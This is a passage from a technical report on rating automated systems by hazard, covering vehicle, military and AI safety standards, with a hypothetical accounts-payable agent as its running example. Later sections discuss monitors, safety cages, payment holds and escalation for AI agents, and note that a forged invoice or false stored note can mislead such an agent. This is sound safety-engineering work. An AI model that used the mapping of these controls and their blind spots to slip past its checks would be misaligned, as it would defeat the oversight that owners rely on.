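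The last column refers to the operational design domain, the conditions in which a feature is designed to work, such as road types, speeds, weather, lighting and places. SAE International treats the domain and the division of work as separate, and requires both for an accurate description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have been Level 4 for decades. A Level 3 car that can drive on open roads and in bad weather is much harder to build, despite its lower level.

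A vehicle's operating domain is often a better guide to possible damage than its automation level. A two-tonne Level 4 shuttle at 20 km/h has about 31 kilojoules of kinetic energy, while a Level 2 car of the same mass at 130 km/h has about 1,300, or 42 times as much.

How firmly the domain limits the vehicle depends on what enforces the limit. Barriers around a shuttle's track hold even if the software fails. On an open road, a Level 3 or 4 feature has to detect when it is about to leave its domain, so the domain is an imposed limit. Level 1 and 2 features may not check for this, in which case the driver has to.

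The 2021 edition of J3016 is still current, and ISO publishes an equivalent text. A revision began in August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The revision has reached the committee-draft stage.

### Steering functions by permitted action

Regulators can also classify a function by what it may do. UN Regulation 79, under which many countries approve steering equipment, sorts automated steering in this way:

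| Category | What the function may do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Steer briefly to stabilise the car or stop it leaving its lane |
| Emergency | Steer briefly to avoid or reduce a collision |
| A | Help with parking and manoeuvring at up to 10 km/h |
| B1 | Help the driver keep the car in its lane |
| B2 | Keep the car in its lane for long periods without further input |
| C | Change lane when the driver commands it |
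| D | Suggest a lane change and carry it out once the driver confirms |
| E | Decide on lane changes and make them without asking |

An approval authority can check such a category without estimating probabilities, because a function either changes lanes or it doesn't. However, the categories mix reach with autonomy. Going from B1 to C extends reach by adding a new action, leaving the lane, while going from C through D to E keeps that action but shifts the decision from the driver to the car. A reviewer should therefore note separately whether a change of letter affects reach or autonomy.

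Some categories also carry numerical limits, which let an inspector measure controllability. For B1, the driver must be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 N. On a wheel with a 19 cm radius, that is a torque of 9.5 Nm, about three times the cap in the example above.

Regulation 79 changes often. A Council of the EU paper lists it among those the UN's vehicle-standards forum might amend in June 2026, so a reviewer should check the current text before relying on a category.

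At the same session, on 24 June, the forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will need a safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the rules cover cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles.

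These rules, draft UN Regulation 185, are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the participating countries on 30 July. It becomes a regulation six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

### Harm without a fault

Lane centring can steer a car off the road even when no part has failed. A working camera may mistake a line of fresh tar for a lane marking, and the controller then follows the tar as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It addresses design limitations and foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep because the system seems to be working well.

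Engineers who use ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose a limitation. In this example, the condition might be fresh tar in low sunlight. They sort driving scenarios by whether each is hazardous and whether it is already known. For a known hazardous scenario, they can improve the design or narrow the operational design domain, perhaps by switching lane centring off where the markings are poor. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios by testing in simulation and on the road. Testing can't show that they have found them all, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

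ISO 21448 has no scale equivalent to the ASILs. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that the standard mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk. A reviewer can reuse the severity and controllability ratings, but a target for random hardware failures doesn't help when the hardware works but the camera misreads the scene.

Machine learning makes this kind of harm more important, because a neural network's errors are rarely faults in the usual sense. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* explains that conventional formal verification doesn't work on deep-learning systems that interpret camera images. Nobody has a settled way yet to show that such a system is safe in road conditions missing from its training data.

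ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to AI components. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes it as a framework for building convincing claims that an AI-based system is safe. The hazard analysis still applies. If a neural network steers the car, the severity of leaving the lane is the same as with hand-written code, and so is the ASIL, but developers need different evidence to show that they have met it.

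### Harm that is not bodily

Car makers already grade some kinds of harm that ISO 26262 leaves out. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, applies when someone attacks a car on purpose. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) describes its requirements as now inseparable from functional safety. Engineers rate the damage an attack could do to road users on four scales, each of which runs from negligible to severe. The standard gives example criteria, roughly as follows:

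| Scale | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Light or moderate injury (S1) | Severe injury, survival probable (S2) | Fatal injury, or survival uncertain (S3) |
| Financial | An inconvenient loss that the person can easily absorb | A substantial loss that the person can overcome | A loss that the person may never overcome |
| Operational | A function works less well | An important function is lost or impaired | A core function is lost or impaired |
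| Privacy | Sensitive data that is hard to link to a person, or ordinary data that is easy to link | Highly sensitive data that is hard to link, or sensitive data that is easy to link | Highly sensitive data that is easy to link |

Suppose a thief copies the signal from a digital key and drives away in an empty car. Nobody is hurt, so the event would rate S0 under ISO 26262 and have no ASIL. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the safety rating is also negligible, but the financial rating might be major and the operational rating severe, since the owner can no longer drive the car.

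The standard combines the damage with the feasibility of the attack, which depends on factors such as the time, skill and equipment an attacker would need. It uses feasibility instead of exposure because an attacker can choose when to trigger a fault. A fault that matters only on icy bends gets a low exposure rating, but an attacker who can trigger it remotely can do so while the vehicle is on one.

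The financial scale rates a loss by what the affected person can bear, not by fixed amounts, so a $50,000 loss could be severe for one car owner and moderate for another. It covers only losses to road users. A manufacturer that wants to count its own losses, such as the cost of a recall, has to add a category. Because the four scales have no common unit, the standard doesn't specify whether a severe loss of privacy is worse than a moderate injury.

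## Classifying software by its authority over a hazard

Engineers can estimate how often a brake pump will fail from records of earlier pumps. A new program has no such record, and it may run correctly for years before it receives an input its programmers never considered. Some standards therefore rate software by its control authority, meaning how directly it controls a hazardous function and whether anything independent can stop it.

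One of these standards is the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which engineers usually cite as MIL-STD-882E. For hardware, it combines the severity of an accident with its probability. For software, it keeps severity but replaces probability with control authority, on the grounds that historical data cannot show how likely a single software function is to fail.

The 2012 wording of the software tables still appears to be in force. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, lists the first set of changes, which the Department issued in September 2023. Most concern harm to civilians, and none concern the software tables. A standards catalogue lists the amended text, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), as current. A larger revision may follow. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a working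 group found 62 gaps in the standard, but the Department had not yet decided whether to revise it or adopt another.

### Severity in injuries, damage and money

| Category | People | Environment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to $10 million |
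| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

An accident needs to meet only one criterion to fall into a category. An accident that kills someone is catastrophic, and so is one that costs $10 million and hurts nobody. Catastrophic is the highest category, so a loss of $10 billion gets the same rating as a loss of $10 million.

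The money thresholds are fixed amounts, unlike the financial scale in the car cybersecurity standard, which depends on how much the victim can afford to lose. A project can use different thresholds if it gets formal approval and derives them from the standard's tables. For example, a company that would go bankrupt after losing $2 million has good reason to lower them.

### Five degrees of control

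The examples in this table are for the warehouse robot.

| Control category | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls a hazardous function, and nothing else can detect a failure and prevent the accident | Software moves the arm, and there is no protective stop |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls a hazardous function but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act, or displays a warning that an operator must act on immediately | A separate scanner circuit cuts the power when someone comes close |
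| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards for each hazard | The arm moves only if a second controller with its own sensors agrees, and it brakes if either controller fails |
| 4. Influential | Gives operators safety-related information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | Software charts last month's near misses |
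| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous equipment nor provides safety-related information | Software counts parcels |

Software is "autonomous" in this classification only if no independent safeguard can stop it in time. The safeguard can be a person, another program or a piece of hardware. A robot arm that plans every movement without a person's approval is therefore only semi-autonomous if an independent circuit can stop it in time.

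The categories also cover some indirect reach. Software that only displays a warning is in category 2 if an accident will happen unless the operator responds at once.

The standard defines the categories without explaining how to assign them. Tran, Tran and Tran (2022), in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, found almost nothing published on the question and propose a method of their own:

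1. Break each hazardous function into smaller functions, and note which piece of software or hardware, or which person, performs each one.
2. Start with the whole function in category 1. Each smaller function inherits that category unless its design matches the description of one with less authority.
3. Work back up. If all the smaller functions have less authority than the whole, the whole may move to a lower-authority category too.

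If several hazardous functions share a piece of software, it takes the category with the most authority among them. Because classification starts from category 1, whoever claims that a safeguard exists must prove it, and an undocumented safeguard does not count.

Category labels vary, even within the US military. AEDC, an Air Force test complex, has its own version of the matrix, which labels the categories A to E and merges the standard's medium and low risk levels into one. A reviewer who inherits a rating should check which version of the matrix was used.

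### From category to required work

The severity and the control category together give a software criticality index from 1 to 5:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

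The index determines how thoroughly the developers must analyse and test the software.

| Index | Required analysis | Required testing | Risk level if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth safety testing | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth safety testing | Medium |
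| 4 | None | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None | None | Not applicable |

The index sets a minimum amount of work rather than measuring risk, and the work may uncover hazards that need fixing. If developers skip some of the work, the program manager has to either pay for what is missing or submit the risk in the last column for formal acceptance. Tran and colleagues refer readers to an implementation guide from the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities (2018) for the detailed tasks.

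Moving software from category 1 to category 2, where an independent safeguard has time to intervene, lowers the required work only for critical accidents. To reduce the work for a catastrophic accident, a designer needs category 3, in which the software cannot complete the action alone.

### AI and the safety function

Index 1 is hard to satisfy for a neural network. Engineers can read the code that runs the network, but the network's behaviour comes from a vast set of learned numbers.

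ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from the Bureau of Indian Standards, deals with this by classifying the parts of an AI component separately. The ordinary software libraries that a neural network runs on can be Class I, while the learned model itself is more likely to be Class II or III, which existing standards cover only partly or not at all.

The technical report's usage levels describe the AI's relationship to a safety function. The examples here use the warehouse robot's protective stop.

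| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make automated decisions | A neural network decides whether a camera image shows a person, and triggers the stop |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make automated decisions | A network looks for signs of wear in the scanner and reports them to a technician |
| B1 | Helps only during development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes code for the stop |
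| B2 | Helps only during development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | An AI tool writes code for a warning light |
| C | Is outside the safety function but affects it indirectly | A motion planner often sends the arm close to people, so the stop has to act more often |
| D | Has no effect on the safety function, because engineers have isolated it and controlled its behaviour | Stock-forecasting software runs on a separate computer |

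Class III components can be approved only at level D. At every other level, Class II components must meet extra requirements suited to that level. Components at levels A1 to C may learn only during development, while those at D may continue learning in use.

The usage levels and the US military's control categories can rank the same software very differently. If AI plans a robot arm's movements and a scanner circuit stops the arm, MIL-STD-882E puts the planner in the semi-autonomous category, the second-highest of five. The technical report puts it at level C, the second-lowest of six, because the planner is outside the safety function. A reviewer of an AI system needs to know both the software's power to cause an accident, which MIL-STD-882E grades, and the AI's power to weaken the protection against one, which the technical report grades.

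The technical report gives guidance rather than requirements and presents its classification as an example. Its planned successor is a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. A reviewer should check with ISO whether it has been published before relying on the 2024 table.

### Back-up, supervision and redundancy

According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a design that stays safe when the AI fails is preferable to one that relies only on better AI. The text describes three such designs, which engineers can use alone or together.

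In a back-up design, a monitor watches the AI and switches to something simpler when it detects a problem. For a robot, the back-up might be a conventional controller or a switch that cuts the power. For the accounts-payable agent, it might be a clerk who takes over the invoices.

Detecting the trouble is the hard part. A monitor can check whether the AI's inputs resemble its training data, but simple limits on each input are unlikely to reveal gaps in that data. The AI's confidence is a poor guide because classifiers often give wrong answers confidently. The monitor must also act while the system can still reach a safe state.

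In a supervision design, conventional software confines the AI's outputs to a safe range. Engineers sometimes call this a safety cage. If the range is too narrow, the AI just imitates that software and is no longer worth using.

A fixed range for each output is usually not enough when danger builds up over time. The same motor command can be safe for a slow arm and unsafe for a fast one, so the permitted range has to depend on the arm's current state. Similarly, the accounts-payable agent could send $10 million in transfers that each stay within a $50,000 limit, so its supervisor also has to track the running total.

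In a redundant design, several models do the same task and a voting rule combines their answers. This helps only if the models make different mistakes. Developers can make that more likely by varying the teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware. Even so, two very different models might both accept a forged invoice because they both read the same false bank details.

### Rating the accounts-payable agent

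MIL-STD-882E does not clearly cover misdirected payments. It defines monetary loss as the cost of repairs, replacements, environmental clean-up, injuries, environmental liabilities and fines, and money sent to the wrong account is none of these. A reviewer who applies its monetary-loss thresholds to a payment agent is therefore extending the standard and should record that.

The rating then depends on what the reviewer counts as one accident. The table puts the agent in category 1, on the assumption that nothing independent checks its transfers.

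| Unit of account | Possible loss | Severity | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transfer | $50,000 | Negligible | 4 |
| Two transfers | $100,000 | Marginal | 3 |
| One hour, at 25 transfers an hour | $1.25 million | Critical | 1 |
| One day | $10 million | Catastrophic | 1 |

The same agent needs only some safety testing if the reviewer counts single transfers, but it needs the most thorough analysis in the standard if the reviewer counts a day's transfers.

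The best unit is the loss before intervention. It fits the standard's definition of a mishap as an event or series of events. Software faults often repeat, as one did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. If one faulty rule sends 25 payments to the wrong accounts, the company has had one $1.25 million accident rather than 25 negligible ones.

Counting single transfers also rewards owners for splitting payments into smaller ones. An owner could cut the limit to $5,000 and allow 2,000 transfers a day, and the possible daily loss would still be $10 million. A day is a less misleading unit, but the choice is arbitrary. Over a year of 250 working days, the agent could send $2.5 billion, but nobody expects a fault to go unnoticed that long. Measuring the possible loss over the delay before intervention ties the period to how long a fault could last.

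This approach is weak because an owner has a motive to understate the delay. Until the finance team has shown in a drill that it can notice a fault and cut off the agent within an hour, a reviewer should assume the fault lasts all day. The hourly figure also requires a control that limits the agent to 25 transfers an hour. With only a daily limit, the severity is catastrophic even if the team reacts within the hour.

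A reviewer also has to decide which losses to count together. Two unrelated mistakes a month apart are separate accidents. But if the owner divides the work among ten agents that run on the same model, one flaw could affect them all, so the reviewer should add up their losses.

### How a hold on payments changes the category

If the owner has the bank hold every transfer before the money leaves, the control category depends on what happens to a held transfer when nobody acts.

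If the bank sends the money after four hours unless an independent checker cancels the payment, the agent is in category 2. The hold gives the checker time to intervene, but every payment goes through if the checker is ill or overloaded. If the bank keeps the money until the checker releases it, the agent may be in category 3, because it cannot complete a payment without the checker.

| Arrangement | Control category | Index for a $1.25 million loss | Index for a $10 million loss |
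|---|---|---|---|
| No hold | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Money leaves unless the checker cancels | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Money stays until the checker releases it | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The difference between an hour's loss and a day's loss affects the index only when there is a hold. With an hourly cap and a hold that needs a release, the index rises from 1 to 3, so the owner no longer has to analyse the design and code, which would be hard to do for a language model.

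The hold should count only once. It already lowers the agent's control authority, so the reviewer should rate severity as if the hold had failed. Otherwise the possible loss would shrink to almost nothing, and the agent would look negligible because of a safeguard that nobody had yet examined. The finance team's one-hour response does belong in the severity rating, because it limits the size of a loss that has already begun.

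Category 3 requires several independent safeguards for each hazard, so one clerk who clicks "approve" is not enough to put the agent there. The owner might also have the bank check that the account name matches the supplier's.

### What evidence the hold needs

Tran and colleagues give six marks of an independent controller. This table applies them to a payment hold.

| Mark of independence | Evidence for the payment hold |
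|---|---|
| It uses different data | The checker takes bank details from the signed contract, not from records that the agent can edit |
| It decides independently | The checker applies separate criteria and does not simply confirm the agent's recommendation |
| It acts independently | The bank holds the money, and the agent's login cannot release it or change the rules |
| Different people built it | The checking software comes from another team and does not use the same model |
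| It operates independently | It has its own login and server |
| It fails independently | In tests, the hold keeps working when the agent crashes or floods it with requests |

The owner should also test the whole arrangement by submitting dummy payments with wrong account numbers and recording how many the checker stops.

Even a well-designed hold can fail if the company has too few checkers. If a checker spends five minutes phoning each supplier, 200 transfers take 1,000 minutes, but an eight-hour day has only 480. The company would need three checkers. With only one, either payments would pile up or the checker would stop phoning suppliers.

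An instruction to be careful is much weaker evidence of safety than a bank's hold on payments. The Department of Defense ranks safeguards by effectiveness, starting with removing the hazard and ending with signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. It advises against relying on that last group alone when an accident could be critical or catastrophic. A written policy that tells clerks to watch for unusual payments belongs in the last group. A line in the agent's instructions that forbids payments to unknown accounts should be considered no stronger than that policy, because the agent may fail to follow it.

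Under ISO/IEC TR 5469, the hold would be the safety function if the reviewer counts lost money as harm. An agent that can release its own payments is then part of the safety function, at level A1. If it can only submit payments, it is at level C, because its errors determine how often the hold is needed. Read literally, the technical report's table then provides no way to approve the agent if its language model is Class III. To argue for level D, the owner would have to show that the agent cannot affect how well the hold works, for example by capping requests at a number the checkers can handle.

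A hold on the agent's own transfers does not stop it from editing suppliers' bank details. The clerk's $400,000 payments go through a separate process that relies on those records. The clerk completes each payment but does not meet the test of independence, because the account number comes from the agent. Losses could reach $4 million before the first complaint, so this channel is critical. It is in category 1 and stays at index 1 until someone checks the account numbers against another source.

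## Deciding which parts of the standards carry over to digital actions

The standards for robots, vehicles and military software rest on assumptions that fit machines so well that engineers seldom state them. Some of these assumptions also fit an agent that edits records and sends money, but others need to be replaced.

| Premise | For digital actions | Best substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers can list a system's functions beforehand | Holds with a change | List permissions where a tool is open-ended |
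| Energy and place limit the harm | Holds with a change for money, fails for information | Account balances and access rights |
| Someone can intervene in time | Holds with a change | Delay the action on purpose |
| Copies fail independently | Fails | Checks that work in a different way |
| Engineers can rate attacks separately from failures | Fails if outsiders can send the agent text | One severity rating, two ratings of likelihood |
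| Engineers can estimate failure rates | Usually fails for the agent, can hold for its safeguards | Test the safeguard |

### Listing the functions

The prompts that Becker and colleagues used to find malfunctions in lane centring also work on a tool that edits bank details. The tool could fail to save a change, save the wrong number, alter the wrong supplier's record, or make a change nobody requested. An open-ended tool such as a browser has no such list of malfunctions, so the reviewer has to list the actions its accounts permit.

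The owner can also make the list finite again by restricting which records a tool can access or which values it accepts, which Safin and Balta call tool fencing. The tool itself rejects anything else, so the limit doesn't depend on the model following instructions. For example, an editing tool might accept a new postal address but reject a new account number. However, a person then has to make every change the tool rejects.

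### Limiting the harm

A robot needs more energy to do more damage and can only hurt people within its reach, but transferring $50 million takes no more effort than transferring $50, and the money can go to another continent.

Money has its own limits, though. If the company's account holds $20 million and has no overdraft, the agent cannot send more than that, whatever it does. The balance corresponds to the robot's maximum energy, while a $50,000 cap in the transfer tool is more like a speed limiter. Indirect payments still need to be traced separately.

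Information has no built-in limit like the balance of an account, which caps how much can be spent. Once a customer list has left the company, anyone who holds it can copy it as many times as they like. The reviewer can only restrict which records the agent can read and where it can send them.

### Intervening in time

A faulty agent can act faster than a finance team can react. But the owner can make many digital actions provisional, for example by holding a payment for four hours while a colleague reviews it. This is an advantage over machinery, where a collision can't be delayed for review.

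In what Safin and Balta call write staging, the agent writes a draft, and the change takes effect only when someone commits it. This makes a hard-to-undo action easy to undo. It works best if the accounting system already separates proposing a change from committing it. Otherwise the owner has to build a layer that does so, which adds delay.

Time alone is not enough, because somebody also has to notice the error. A driver can feel a car swerve, but a wrong account number is hard to notice because it looks like any other. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, where the work always pauses for a person, from escalation, where the agent decides when to ask. In one of their examples, a public body used an agent to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. The public body dropped the checkpoint as the classifier became more accurate but kept a rule that sent low-confidence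 items to an expert.

That may be reasonable for documents, since a colleague who receives the wrong one can pass it on. Escalation protects less well against a forged invoice, because the agent may be fully confident that the invoice is genuine. A reviewer should give credit for escalation only if tests show that the agent escalates the cases it would otherwise get wrong.

### Failing together

Physical standards already allow for some shared failures. Rockwell Automation's *Logix SIS Safety Data* gives a common-cause share of 2% for one safety controller. A figure that small is implausible for ten copies of one language model reading the same forged invoice, because every copy has the same weaknesses.

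Separately written programs also fail together more often than chance would predict. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed simultaneously often enough to reject, at the 99% level, the hypothesis that they failed independently.

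*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that some inputs are harder than others. If one version of a program fails on an input, the next is therefore more likely to fail on it too, even if the two teams never spoke to each other.

Testing may not reveal that programs tend to fail together. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each of three programs fails about once in 10,000 hours, and the system fails if two of them fail together. If the programs failed independently, the system would fail about once in 33 million hours. If the true figure were once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300.

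A check on an agent's work need not be another copy of the agent. Phoning the supplier to confirm an invoice, for example, does not depend on how the invoice looks, so an invoice that fools the agent does not make the call any less reliable.

### Attacks that look like ordinary work

Car makers rate malfunctions under one standard and attacks under another. The separation works when an attacker has to break in, but someone can mislead the accounts-payable agent just by sending an invoice. The agent then makes the same mistake it might make with a genuine but badly printed invoice.

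The same flaw can also cause failures at very different rates depending on whether it is triggered by chance or on purpose. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) describes programs that stop doing their critical job and enter a maintenance mode when they receive a particular combination of inputs. That combination might never occur in years of normal records, but an insider who knows it could trigger the failure almost continuously. This is one reason IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider security.

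Accidents and attacks may still merit separate ratings, because their likelihoods differ even when the damage is the same. A reviewer can rate severity once, rate the likelihood of each separately, and use the higher of the two resulting classes.

### Rating a change of bank details

Suppose the agent replaces a supplier's account number with a wrong one, and the clerk pays before anyone corrects it. Read literally, ISO 26262 gives this event a severity of S0 because nobody is hurt, and therefore no ASIL. A useful rating needs criteria that cover harm other than physical injury.

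| Scale | Question for a car | Question for changed bank details | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | What is the worst likely injury? | How well could the affected parties bear the loss? | S2 |
| Exposure | How much driving time does the situation take up? | Will anyone pay from this record? | E4 |
| Controllability | How many drivers could avoid the harm? | How many wrong changes would someone correct before the money leaves? | C3 |

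Severity needs a new definition. The financial scale from the car cybersecurity standard is a reasonable start, with moderate, major and severe losses rated S1, S2 and S3. A repeated fault could cost the company $4 million before the first complaint. The company has $20 million in the bank, so it could overcome this substantial loss, and the rating is S2. If the loss could bankrupt the company, the rating would be S3.

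Exposure also changes. A steering fault harms nobody while the car is parked, and a mechanic may fix it before the next drive. A wrong account number stays in the record until the next payment. If the company pays the supplier every month, that payment is almost certain, so the rating is E4. A low exposure rating makes sense only for suppliers the company no longer expects to pay.

The percentages used for controllability can carry over if they refer to errors instead of drivers. Suppose payments are monthly, errors occur at random times, and an employee compares changed records with the signed contracts every week and catches every wrong number. Each error then stays in place for 3.5 days on average, so about 12% of errors (3.5 ÷ 30) would affect a payment before the employee catches them. A daily check would reduce this to about 2%.

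| Check of changed records | Accidental errors caught in time | Rating | Class for accidents | Class if an attacker picks the moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | C3 | C | C |
| Weekly | 88% | C3 | C | C |
| Daily | 98% | C2 | B | C |
| Before every payment | At least 99% | C1 | A | A |

The classes come from the car makers' table. A daily check does not count as protection against attack, because an attacker could submit the false details just after the check and just before a payment. A check before every payment does count, provided the employee uses data that neither the agent nor the attacker can alter.

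As with an external torque cap, the check's own dependability has to match the class that would apply without it, which is C.

### How long a clean record has to be

Each class demands some evidence that dangerous failures are rare. The obvious evidence is a long run without one.

Suppose an agent fails dangerously at random, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the rate is below a limit, a tester needs a clean run so long that an agent at the limit would have only a 5% chance of achieving it:

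e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln 20 ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

For a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours, the run has to last 300,000 hours, or about 34 years. That limit is the least demanding one in IEC 61508 for a safety function that works continuously. Ladkin lists the hours for all four levels:

| Safety integrity level | Less than one dangerous failure in | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Years, running nonstop |
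|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 |

For 99% confidence, every run has to be about 50% longer. If the agent fails during the test and the developers change it, the test should start over, because the change can introduce a new fault.

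Strictly, these limits apply to safety functions rather than to software alone. Under IEC 61508, software developers are mostly expected to follow recommended methods and do not have to demonstrate a failure rate. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, know of very few cases in which anyone has adequately demonstrated a failure rate to an assessor. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard recommends statistical testing most strongly at SIL 4, the level at which such testing takes longest.

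A clean record also predicts less than people tend to assume. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer with no other information should expect only a 50% chance that a program will run without failing for as long as it already has, such as a second year after one year without an incident.

Testers also can't shorten the run by making the work harder. Engineers can overload a bridge and infer that it will carry lighter traffic, but software has no comparable measure of stress. An agent that handles a complicated $49,000 invoice correctly may still fail on a simple one for $12.

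### Running a thousand copies

A thousand copies of an agent can accumulate 300,000 hours in 300 hours, or 12.5 days. This counts as 300,000 hours of testing only if the copies handle independent situations that represent the agent's future work. If they all read the same invoices, the test provides little more evidence than running one copy would, and if they all run in March, the test doesn't cover the end-of-year accounts.

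Ladkin and Littlewood insist that past and future inputs must follow exactly the same distribution. A single new kind of input can invalidate the result, as the maintenance mode shows, and so can a hidden dependency. Ladkin describes developers who were sure that their software did not rely on GPS, but when assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every failure. In the bank-details example, the first complaint arrives after a month, so a 12.5-day test could record no failures even though several payments had already gone to the wrong accounts.

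Finally, the chance of failure must not depend on what happened earlier. An agent that starts each invoice afresh may come close to meeting this condition, but one that keeps notes from earlier invoices may not, because a false note could cause errors on later ones.

### When testing can still work

Butler and Finelli wrote mainly about aircraft and similar systems. They estimate that testing for a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight would take more than a million years, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They class one failure in 100,000 hours as moderate reliability, which is far easier to test.

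They also identify an exception for slow systems that testers can run faster than real time. The accounts-payable agent could qualify. At 25 transfers an hour, it would make 7.5 million transfers in 300,000 hours. If a simulated transfer takes ten seconds, 100 machines could finish them in about nine days.

The simulation then becomes the difficult part, because someone has to produce 7.5 million realistic invoices and know the right answer to each. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) return to the question after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and observe that cheaper computing has made much longer tests feasible, so confidence now depends more on whether the test equipment and the judgement of correct answers can be trusted. They also reject the idea that their earlier work set a fixed numerical limit, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

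A safeguard is often easier to test than the agent. A hold on payments either stops a wrong payment or misses it, so testers can count attempts instead of hours. If the hold stops all 300 dummy payments in a test, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 100 wrong payments. At five minutes per payment, a checker would need 25 hours to review the dummies. The testers should mix them with real payments, because people are more careful when they know they are being tested.

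The two kinds of evidence can be combined. Suppose 3,000 clean hours show that the agent attempts a wrong payment less than once in 1,000 hours, and the dummy payments show that the hold misses fewer than one in 100. Together, these results suggest that a wrong payment gets out less than once in 100,000 hours. Testing takes about four months this way, instead of 34 years. Each result has 95% confidence and either could be wrong, so the combined confidence is at least 90%.

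This result is valid only if the agent's real mistakes are no harder to spot than the dummies. If the agent fails mainly on expert forgeries, crude dummies will make the hold look more effective than it is.

### Proposals from 2026

Three frameworks published in 2026 offer ready-made classes for AI systems. None of them has been through an empirical test.

*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) borrows most directly from the car standard. It relates the impact of a wrong output to severity, the model's autonomy to controllability, and the amount of use to exposure. It then combines three levels of impact with four levels of autonomy to give a risk level from minimal to high.

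Otten and colleagues give two examples. One is a tool that suggests better wording for engineering requirements. Its risk is low because an engineer approves every change. The other tells people without legal training whether a law applies to them. It only gives an answer, but Otten and colleagues rate it as fully automated and high-risk because its users cannot check that answer. Considering whether users can check a tool's output is a sensible way to count indirect reach.

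However, the translation drops exposure from the final table, so a tool that one person uses once a year gets the same risk level as one that a whole company uses daily. Autonomy is also an imperfect substitute for controllability. Two agents may both send payments without approval, but one agent's mistakes are much easier to stop if its bank holds the money for four hours.

Safin and Balta avoid this problem by grading agency separately from autonomy. Their five agency levels are working only on supplied text (L1), using safe local tools (L2), having read-only access (L3), making changes that are easy to undo (L4), and making changes that are hard to undo (L5). Only L4 and L5 involve changes to outside systems, so they have to cover nearly everything that counts as reach.

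The border between L4 and L5 is also unclear. Safin and Balta put editable fields at L4 and updates to authoritative records at L5, but a supplier's bank details are both an editable field and part of an authoritative record. In their second example, an agent writes eligibility rules for public funding into a database. They place it at L4, the reversible level, yet later describe the risk as "irreversible rule generation". They also count a tool towards an agent's level only if it helps with the task at hand, so a forgotten payroll tool would not raise an invoice agent's level, although the agent could still use it.

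*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, access to other systems and the sensitivity of its data. An agent that scores 3 on any dimension, or is fully autonomous, is placed in Tier 3, the highest, so that low scores on other dimensions cannot offset a serious risk.

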